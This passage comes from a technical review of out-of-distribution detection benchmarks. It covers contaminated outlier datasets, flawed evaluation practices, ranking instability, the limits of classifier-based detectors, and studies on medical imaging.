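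| Species | animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | other ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | other ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | other ImageNet classes | 32.1% |
| Textures | patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | plants | 2.5% |

Some outlier classes duplicated ID classes under another name, such as "hayfield" and "hay". Others had distinct labels, but their images contained objects from ID classes. For example, the "striped" images in Textures often showed zebras, and pictures of table knives also showed plates.

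These rates come from a strict rule that classed an image as ID if it contained an ID object, even in the background. Counting only the main subject would give lower rates, but background objects do affect the results. For example, a vision transformer confidently recognized a roadside pole in a photograph of an empty desert road, and the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 recognized nothing in the same photograph, and its low confidence was counted as detecting an outlier.

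Removing the contaminated images cut the transformer's miss rate on Species by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis score was already ahead before the images were removed, and removing them widened its lead.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") from 64 classes, and it is one of the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. They inspected every image themselves and discarded any that might show an ID object. As they worked, the screen displayed a network's top five predictions to remind them of the thousand class names.

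On NINCO, only the relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on cosine similarity beat the softmax score fairly consistently across networks. The plain Mahalanobis score gave the best single result, on a pretrained vision transformer, but often did worse on other networks. Even the best combination of score and network missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. The seals can be told apart, since a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them.

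Bitterwolf and colleagues also introduced the synthetic tests that Müller and Hein later used for Mahalanobis++. ViM and both Mahalanobis scores each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Testing on photographs alone would not have revealed these failures.

### New objects or new styles

Most of NINCO's images come from sources other than ImageNet, so a detector could partly be responding to differences in how people collected them. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to isolate semantic shift by taking outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection to which ImageNet-1K belongs. They narrowed down its classes as follows:

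1. Remove the ID classes and any broader or narrower versions of them.
2. Remove all living things, because ImageNet classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle, an ID class, but the hierarchy does not connect the two.
3. Remove classes that a network might reasonably treat as familiar. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual example of a known category.
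4. Inspect the remaining classes by hand and remove those that look like ID classes, such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC for seven of the detectors. In the last column, the ID images are drawings and other artistic versions of known classes, from ImageNet-R.

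| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs. OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

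ASH-B beat the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but fell slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beat it by as much as one point. Covariate shift may not fully explain this difference. ImageNet-OOD was harder for the softmax score too, so the newer detectors may help most with easy outliers. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals or plants, so results on it don't show how these detectors would handle a new species.

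The last column gives more direct evidence. Every detector tended to rate a drawing of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an unknown one, and the softmax score did so least. To check that the drawings were not just further from the training data, Yang and colleagues compared groups of images at similar distances from ImageNet-1K, measured with features from a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the artistic images better than the images of new objects.

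They also applied detectors to ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They reasoned that an untrained network has no in-distribution data, so AUROC should be about 50% for any images. AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. The reasoning works best for scores that use only the network's output, because a detector that stores the feature vectors of training images has in-distribution data even if the network's weights are random.

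The maximum logit made its small gain over the softmax score on ImageNet-OOD by ranking misclassified ID images as more familiar. The two scores ranked the new objects almost identically. Ranking misclassified images as more familiar helps when every ID image should pass. But when Yang and colleagues counted those images as ones to flag, the maximum logit's AUROC was 84.1%, compared with 86.9% for the softmax score.

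### Badly resized images

Liang and colleagues, who introduced ODIN, released two sets of outliers for testing networks trained on CIFAR, one of LSUN scenes and one of ImageNet photographs, both reduced to CIFAR size. *CSI* (2020) reported that an incorrect resizing procedure had left artifacts in both sets. A detector could pick out these images from simple pixel statistics without recognizing anything in them.

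The paper includes results on correctly resized versions. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The rotation detector learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Neither this detector nor this version of CSI uses class labels.

| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
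| Rotation | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

In this case, the fault changed a ranking. The rotation detector beat the softmax score by about two points on the original ImageNet images but trailed it by four on the fixed ones. The softmax score hardly changed between the two sets, so the artifacts seem to have helped some detectors much more than others.

### Settings tuned on the test outliers

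ODIN and the original Mahalanobis detector were tuned on the same outlier sets used to test them. When Lee and colleagues tuned both detectors on adversarial images instead, the effect varied. On one network, ODIN caught 39.8% of house-number images, down from 70.6%, and the Mahalanobis detector caught 62.2%, down from 82.5%. With LSUN scenes as the outliers, neither result changed by more than one percentage point.

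Tuning on test outliers therefore greatly exaggerated some results and barely exaggerated others, but the Mahalanobis detector still outperformed ODIN in these comparisons.

Later researchers tried several ways around the problem. *No True State-of-the-Art?* found no principled way to choose the size of the pixel changes without outliers, and set the size to zero when it had no outliers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) also used versions of the detectors that need no outliers for tuning. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) made artificial outliers from random noise, blends of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 pieces and shuffled. This is fairer than tuning on the test outliers, but the settings that work best on noise and scrambled images may not work well on photos of an unfamiliar animal.

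### A trained class labeled as an outlier

To get difficult outliers, researchers sometimes designate one class of a dataset as OOD, which they must then remove from the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, describes what happened when the class was not removed.

One detector for scanned documents switched off random parts of a network and computed a Mahalanobis score from how the features changed. Its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, when memos were used as the outliers. But memos were one of the network's training classes, and the detector had also used them to estimate what in-distribution documents look like, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC with memos as the outliers rose to 91.1%.

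Retraining a network for every suspicious class is expensive, so Balachandran proposed a cheaper test that uses feature vectors from the existing network:

1. Train a linear classifier, with labels, to separate ID inputs from the supposed outliers.
2. Score the inputs with the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors, fitted only to ID training data.
3. Raise an alarm if the classifier's AUROC is at least 95% but neither detector reaches 65%.

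A network learns distinctive features for a class it trains on, so a classifier with labels can separate that class easily, while a detector fitted to the same class cannot. A new class that is merely hard to detect should also be harder for the classifier to separate. For instance, when Balachandran held out a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors did little better than chance, and the classifier's AUROC was only 88.2%.

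Balachandran checked the test on 52 cases built from four CIFAR networks. In 20 of them, the detectors' ID data included the supposed outlier class, and the test flagged 18 of these leaks (90% sensitivity). Both leaks it missed involved cats. It wrongly flagged one of the 32 cases without a leak (97% specificity). Because the cases share only four networks, these rates may not hold for other models.

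Comparing each detector's results with and without the suspicious class in its ID data was more reliable than using the fixed thresholds. When Balachandran removed the cats from the ID data, the better detector's AUROC on a ResNet-50 rose from 77.5% to 99.2%. The memo leak had inspired the thresholds, but the test detected it in only two of five runs when applied to feature vectors, as Balachandran recommends.

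Balachandran then ran the test on 24 standard pairings of a network with an outlier dataset. The test raised one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Balachandran considers this a false alarm, because CIFAR-10's broad categories resemble many CIFAR-100 classes and are hard to detect as outliers even without a leak.

This audit is more informative about false alarms than about how common leaks are, because each pairing took its outliers from a separate dataset. That ruled out the mistake of reusing a training class from the same dataset as outliers. The test also misses other kinds of overlap. It raised no alarm when STL-10 served as the outliers for CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes.

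Ascarate and colleagues (2026) independently proposed another check that needs no retraining. According to Balachandran, it measures how many of an outlier's nearest neighbors in feature space are ID. In Balachandran's reimplementation, it separated leaks from clean cases with an AUROC of 52%, compared with 99.5% for Balachandran's own test. The check can miss a leaked class that forms a tight cluster, because the nearest neighbors of its members are mostly each other. The comparison somewhat favors Balachandran, who designed the cases around this type of leak, while Ascarate and colleagues were looking for held-out classes that overlap with the ID data. An auditor could reasonably run both tests.

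### Stability of rankings

Even a benchmark without these faults can give an unstable ranking. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven lightweight anomaly detectors, including nearest neighbors and isolation forests, on 690 datasets. They varied the choice of datasets, the detectors' settings, the metric and the random seed, then measured how much each detector's rank changed:

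$$\sigma_{\text{rank}} = \text{mean}_{\text{detectors}}\big(\text{std}_{\text{benchmarks}}(\text{rank})\big)$$

The observed instability, measured as the standard deviation of a detector's rank across benchmarks, was about 0.34. A detector that ranked second in half of the benchmarks and fourth in the other half would have a standard deviation of 1. The observed value is still substantial, since the average ranks of the best and worst detectors differed by only 1.51.

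Five of the seven detectors came first in more than 10% of the benchmark versions. For any competitive detector, trying at most eight random versions was enough to find one where it came first. This would not work for the other two, which were weak detectors. One came first once in 1,016 versions, and the other never did.

The settings and the number of datasets had the largest effects, the metric had a smaller effect, and the random seed hardly mattered. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, which would reduce the instability to about 0.2. OpenOOD v1.5 has five OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K.

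None of the seven was a deep OOD detector, so the figures may not apply to deep detectors. Klüttermann and colleagues expect settings to matter even more for deep methods, which have more settings. Random seeds can matter more too. Zhang and colleagues found that, over three training runs on CIFAR-10, far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for nearest neighbors but 15.5 for OpenGAN, which trains a generative adversarial network on the features.

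OpenOOD v1.5 also partially replicates earlier work on deep detectors, since it reran about 40 methods on shared networks. Lee and colleagues had found that adding layers to the Mahalanobis detector greatly improved it, but in OpenOOD v1.5 the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer one on all four ID datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, far-OOD AUROC was 73.9% for the multi-layer version and 89.7% for the single-layer one. One possible reason is that the detector was no longer tuned on test outliers, but the networks and outliers were also different.

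### Repairs

OpenOOD v1.5 addressed several of these faults. It added NINCO and separate outliers for tuning, excluded the badly resized images, and repeated most training runs, whereas the first version had relied on a single run. In May 2023, the PyTorch-OOD software library still included the resized images and ImageNet-O, which is biased against the softmax score because its images were chosen for being classified with high confidence by a ResNet-50.

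Newer papers have started to use the cleaned datasets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, lists both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets.

However, OpenOOD v1.5 still uses SSB-hard, in which 41.6% of the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues could classify contained ID objects. A detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard if it ranked every true outlier above every ID image and scored the contaminated images like other ID images. It could do better only by flagging images that contain ID objects.

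## Experiments that trace detection errors to their causes

A benchmark score measures how often a detector fails, but not why. Li and colleagues ran experiments to separate the causes. They argue that detectors built on classifiers don't measure what the task requires, which is whether an input comes from another distribution. Feature-based scores instead measure whether the input's features are unusual, and softmax and logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign.

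### New objects with familiar features

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly. When dogs were the outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the feature vectors of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify its training images without learning how cats differ from dogs.

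Li and colleagues estimated how much error a better score could remove by training a linear classifier on labeled ID and OOD feature vectors, then testing it on held-out examples. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no labeled outliers to learn from. If the oracle's AUROC is 90%, they treat the remaining 10 points as error that no feature-based detector can avoid. They tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. On the harder outlier datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD examples.

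The oracle sets a limit only for linear detectors. If ID features form a tight cluster and OOD features form a ring around it, no straight line separates them well, but distance from the cluster's center separates them perfectly. The feature vector also leaves out some of what a network computes. Many networks produce it by averaging each feature over all positions in the image, and *Catalyst* improves detection by using statistics from before this averaging. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate for one layer, and some of it may be avoidable.

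### Useful features that a detector cannot identify

A feature vector can contain the information needed to detect an outlier and still get a poor score, because the Mahalanobis distance also adds up differences along many irrelevant axes. Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the outliers to choose the axes. They found the axes along which the combined ID and OOD features varied most, then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the highest AUROC.

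For example, suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 70% with all features and 82% with the chosen ones, while the oracle reaches 90%. With all features, the score is 30 points short of a perfect AUROC. Irrelevant features account for 12 of those points (82 − 70), and features that don't distinguish the two groups account for 10 (100 − 90). The other 8 (90 − 82) have some other cause.

Choosing the axes this way improved AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the best axes differed between outlier datasets. On one vision transformer, the 32 axes chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made textures and iNaturalist photographs much harder to detect.

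The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but they use only ID data. On the vision transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis score when the outliers came from ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes did worse. Adding the normalized softmax and Mahalanobis scores together helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

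Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 tests without leaked classes. A classifier trained with labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without labels matched it. With scientific documents as the new class, for instance, the classifier reached 95.9% and the best detector 86.2%. Some gap is expected, since the classifier was trained on labeled examples of the new class.

### Label uncertainty and novelty

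Softmax and logit scores also struggle to distinguish ambiguous ID images from OOD images. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it is ID, but it has several correct ImageNet labels, so a classifier may reasonably be unsure which one to choose. Li and colleagues used labels from human annotators to find the ImageNet images to which more than one class applied. These images had much higher uncertainty than other ID images, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

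The opposite error occurs when a classifier assigns high confidence to something new. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks, and it classified many dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. Larger networks also assigned high confidence to the "striped" images in the Textures dataset, and logit-based scores could not distinguish these images from ID images. The Textures result is weaker evidence because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of the striped images show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a confident "zebra" prediction would be correct.

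Across 14 ImageNet networks and three outlier datasets, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. An uninformative score would miss 95%, because it would accept OOD and ID images equally often.

The scores missed even more inputs in a test on language. Li and colleagues tested a BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3% on Multi-NLI, the ID dataset. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, the four logit-based scores missed 95% to 96% of the inputs, no better than a random score. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, they missed 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, though its main text gives a figure above 92%.

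SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change between them is a covariate shift. If BART still labels SNLI's caption pairs correctly, its confidence is justified, and flagging them would only reject correct answers. QNLI is a better test of novelty because its task is different.

### Disagreement between networks

One response is to measure a different kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with the photograph of the desk. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having enough data to determine which model is correct. A deep ensemble estimates it by training several networks from different random starting weights and measuring how much they disagree. With $M$ networks that give class probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and an average prediction $\bar p$,

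$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the prediction is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The table shows three inputs to an ensemble of two cat-and-dog classifiers.

| Input | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
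|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous puppy | 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Airplane that divides the networks | 95%, 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Airplane that both call a cat | 95%, 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty correctly separates the puppy from the first airplane, which total uncertainty cannot do. It misses the second airplane because both networks make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With unlimited data, only one model would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement about any input, including OOD ones. They illustrated this with a linear layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. They used a Laplace approximation, which represents the plausible weights by a Gaussian around the best ones, instead of an ensemble. As they added training data, the Gaussian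 narrowed and OOD detection worsened toward that of a single network.

The argument assumes that ID data eventually determine every weight. If a feature responds to wings and is always zero for cats and dogs, no number of cat and dog images would determine its weight, so the networks could weight it differently and disagree about an airplane. The experiment took its features from a network trained on a thousand varied classes, and images of airplanes, dogs and trucks probably activate most of them. It also kept the features fixed, so it doesn't show how an ensemble would behave if its members had learned different features. Still, an ensemble can help only if some members respond to what is new about an input, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

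### Larger models

Networks trained on more varied images should learn more features, including some that distinguish objects outside the ID classes. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, from a ResNet-18 to the largest DINOv2 model. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly with scale and was still over 5% for the largest model. The best of six ordinary detectors always did worse than the oracle, and much of that gap again came from irrelevant features.

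In a wider comparison of 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally had a higher AUROC for the softmax score. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had probably trained on the images that were supposed to be outliers.

Later results are more encouraging. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without further training. The detector fits a single Gaussian to the feature vectors of ID images, ignoring class labels, and scores each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the Gaussian's mean. The table gives its AUROC.

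| DINOv3 model | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs. SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs. NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| Base | 92.3% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Large | 97.0% | 86.5% | 90.8% |

The choice of detector also mattered less as the models grew. Barkley and colleagues tried a second detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks how typical each input looks in its immediate neighborhood. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors fell from 9.3 percentage points with the small model to 0.5 with the large one.

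Only the large model clearly improved on earlier results. The other two had a lower average AUROC on the ImageNet-200 tests than the 83.3% that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the softmax score of an ordinary ResNet-18. The language results were also mixed. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar kinds of requests rose from 79.1% with BERT, an older language model, to 90.3% with the much larger Qwen3-4B. Its AUROC for distinguishing film reviews from other text fell from 96.5% with BERT to 95.1% with Qwen3-4B.

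### Is the approach misspecified?

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting OOD inputs with classifiers trained on ID data is "fundamentally flawed" and has no easy fix. The title of the conference version, *Position* (2025), applies this criticism to supervised classifiers, while the extended version makes a similar claim about essentially all known detection methods.

The experiments show that unusual features and uncertain labels are different from novelty, but they don't show that these are poor evidence of it. On ImageNet-1K, ASH detected far-OOD images with an AUROC of 95.7% using an ordinary classifier. The DINOv3 results count against the broader claim. They don't contradict the narrower one, because DINOv3 was not trained on the ID labels. Its Mahalanobis score measures only whether features are unusual, and with the large model that was often enough to identify new classes.

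Detectors that don't use classifiers can also fall short of the oracle. The proofs about unknown distributions imply that any detector that has seen only ID data can do worse than one that has seen the outliers. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, but that probability depends on what the other distribution is. Someone who doesn't know what outliers to expect therefore has no correctly specified method to switch to.

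The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that good classification accuracy does not ensure that a network can detect a new class. Its training task may not have required the features that distinguish that class. The three-class network that confused dogs with cats is an extreme case. Training on more varied images makes such failures less common, but engineers cannot tell from ID data alone which failures remain.

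### How much a verdict depends on the reference set

Even with useful features, a detector's verdict depends partly on which ID examples happen to be in its reference set. The detector computes its class means from this finite set, and a different sample would have given slightly different means. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) kept the network fixed, redrew the reference examples 200 times with replacement, and measured how much each input's score varied. They call the standard deviation of an input's score across these resamples the input's verdict instability.

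Their detector mainly measures the ordinary distance from an input to the nearest class mean. If a class has $n_c$ reference examples, its estimated mean varies by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_c}$. Only movement toward or away from the input has much effect on the distance. For example, if an input is 10 units from the mean, moving the mean 0.1 units toward it reduces the distance by 0.1, but moving the mean 0.1 units sideways increases the distance by only 0.0005. The instability is therefore approximately

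$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}},$$

where $u$ is the direction from the class mean to the input and $\sigma(u)$ is the standard deviation of the class's features in that direction. The detector also adds a penalty for inputs close to the overall mean of the reference set. This adds a second term to the full formula, but the term is zero for most inputs.

If scores vary in a roughly Gaussian way, the chance that a new reference set would reverse a verdict is

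$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|S(x)-\lambda|}{T(x)}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the detector's threshold and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The table applies this to an input whose score is 0.3 from the threshold, in a direction where the class has a spread of 2.

| Reference examples in the class | Instability | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 23% |
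| 100 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The full formula accounted for 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability across four datasets. Lee and Kang tested the role of class size on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images whose classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference examples. When they replaced each class's count with the average count, the share of variation explained fell from 92% to 28%. They also fitted a detector to the same ImageNet classes twice, first with 400 examples per class and then with 50. The formula predicts that instability will rise by a factor of 2.83, and the median measured rise was a factor of 2.73.

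A detector's decision can be stable and still be wrong. For example, if a network gives dogs and cats the same features, a detector meant to accept only cats will also accept dogs, and a larger reference set will only make it do so more consistently.

### Why abstaining can leave less stable verdicts

People often use an OOD score as a measure of uncertainty and decline to act on the inputs with the highest scores. Lee and Kang tested whether those inputs had the least stable verdicts. For nine of eleven scores, including the Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbor, energy and softmax scores, inputs with higher scores tended to have more stable verdicts.

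The earlier example of a class whose two features have variances of 4 and 0.25 shows how this happens. Under the Mahalanobis score, the point (0, 2) is much more novel than (2, 0) because the class is much narrower along the second feature. For the same reason, the decision about (0, 2) is more stable. With 100 reference examples, the formula gives an instability of 0.05 for (0, 2) and 0.2 for (2, 0).

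In the networks Lee and Kang studied, each class varied a lot along a few directions and very little along many others. ID images differed from their class mean mostly along the high-variance directions. Far-OOD images differed from the class mean along many directions, so the class varied little in the direction of those images. Only two of the eleven scores rose with instability, and both estimate how spread out the nearby examples are.

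Suppose half of a detector's inputs resemble (2, 0) and half resemble (0, 2), so the average instability is 0.125. Declining half of the inputs at random leaves this average unchanged. Declining the half with the highest Mahalanobis scores leaves only inputs like (2, 0), which raises the average to 0.2. The table compares four scores with random abstention in Lee and Kang's tests, averaged over policies that declined up to half of the inputs. Positive numbers mean the remaining verdicts were less stable than after random abstention.

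| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of neighbor distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

The losses were small on the two datasets of ordinary photographs. On DermaMNIST, energy and softmax scores helped because logits partly reflect how common each class is. Inputs assigned to a rare class tend to look more novel, and the detector's decisions about them are also less stable because the class has few reference examples.

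These results concern the stability of one distance-based detector. Lee and Kang did not resample each of the eleven scores, so a negative relationship doesn't show whether the score itself is stable. Average instability also ignores how far each input is from the threshold, although the reversal formula depends on both instability and that distance.

Abstaining on a high score can still make sense if the aim is to avoid classification errors. On CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang compared abstaining by score with abstaining at random, using the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better). The softmax score reduced the area by 67%, while the spread of neighbor distances, the best of the tested scores for stability, increased it by 29%.

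## Studies in medical imaging

A medical image can differ from a network's training data because it shows the wrong body part or a disease absent from that data, comes from a new scanner or hospital, or contains an artifact, such as a pen mark on the skin or blur caused by movement. Any of these differences can make the network's answer unreliable, but tests on ordinary photographs mostly measure whether a detector recognizes new classes.

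### Which inputs should stop a prediction

A network should always withhold its prediction when the scan shows the wrong body part, because a network that outlines lung infections cannot produce a useful result for a spleen. A network that picks a diagnosis from a fixed list should also withhold its prediction when the scan shows an unseen disease, since every diagnosis on the list would be wrong. The same disease may not matter for a network that only outlines the lungs.

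The right response to images from a new scanner depends on whether the network still works on them. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber et al., 2025) repeats an example of two covariate shifts from an earlier review. A classifier trained on X-rays might remain accurate on low-contrast X-rays, but it would probably do much worse on CT scans, which are three-dimensional.

If a hospital replaces its scanner, a detector may flag every scan from then on. Staff would learn more by checking the network's accuracy on a labeled sample from the new scanner. If the network is accurate enough, they can recalibrate the detector. They may not need a detector to notice the change. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that metadata can identify a new device or site, but not an artifact such as ink.

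An out-of-distribution detector should reject an image if an artifact in it could change the network's prediction. This is hard to judge without testing the network on images with and without the artifact.

### Rankings on medical benchmarks

OpenMIBOOD compares 24 post-hoc detectors on three benchmarks built from 14 datasets. The networks classify cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The near-OOD images include other types of cancer, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumors. The table gives near-OOD AUROC for eight of the detectors.

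| Detector | Tissue cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, multiple layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% | 63.9% |
| ASH | 56.0% | 40.2% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
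| Maximum softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

Rankings of detection methods on natural images do not hold for medical images. The last-layer Mahalanobis score does far worse than ASH on ImageNet-1K but better on all three medical benchmarks. The energy score does slightly worse than chance on average.

Scores based on the classifier's output failed partly because the networks gave higher confidence to some unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. When the surgical network labeled an instrument a grasper, its average top probability was 79% on in-distribution frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs. The network seems to have defaulted to "grasper" for instruments that fit no other class.

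Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the layer weights of the multi-layer Mahalanobis score on OOD images from the same datasets as the test images, which gave it a considerable advantage. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the tuning outliers came from other classes, the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer one.

The detector also seems to have relied on changes in how images look. On the tissue slides, it almost perfectly separated a group whose cancer type, species, scanner and hospital all differed from those in the training data. It did much worse on a group from the same scanner and hospital that differed mainly in cell type. A high average on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that a detector can recognize an unfamiliar disease.

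Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based scores do better on medical images because the images vary less and the networks have fewer classes, which may make the features cluster more tightly. They leave this explanation for future research. The choice of which images to flag as OOD may also contribute, since many of their near-OOD datasets differ from the training data in equipment as well as content.

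Entrants in the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), organized by Zimmerer and colleagues, must detect abnormal scans without a diagnostic network. They receive MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of people over 50 who had been referred for a colonoscopy. Many of the abnormalities are synthetic. According to Gutbrod and colleagues, performance varied so much between types of anomaly that no entry was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

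### Simple image statistics as a baseline

If scanners leave a visible mark on images, a detector may not need a neural network to notice it. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this with a method that works as follows:

1. Convert every scan to the same resolution and range of brightness.
2. Count how many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) fall into each brightness band.
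3. Compress these counts into fewer numbers.
4. Use the distance to the nearest training scan as the novelty score.

They compared this histogram method with six others in 13 tests. Some tests used a network that outlines nodules in chest CT scans, and the rest used one that outlines a type of benign tumor in brain MRI scans. The table shows the share of OOD scans that four of the methods missed while accepting 95% of ID scans. The SVD method compares compressed network features, and the MOOD method is a reimplementation of the challenge's best 2022 entry.

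| OOD scans | Histogram | SVD | MOOD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| CT: abdomen | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| CT: COVID-19 patients | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| CT: new scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |
| MRI: new scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| MRI: different tumor | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% |
| MRI: simulated movement | 0% | 58% | 73% | 88% |
| Average of 6 CT tests | 43% | 42% | 36% | 68% |
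| Average of 7 MRI tests | 8% | 21% | 41% | 81% |

The histogram method missed an average of 25% of out-of-distribution scans across the two scan types, compared with 31% for SVD, the next best method. But it missed 88% of CT scans from new scanners, so it is not a dependable check for new equipment either.

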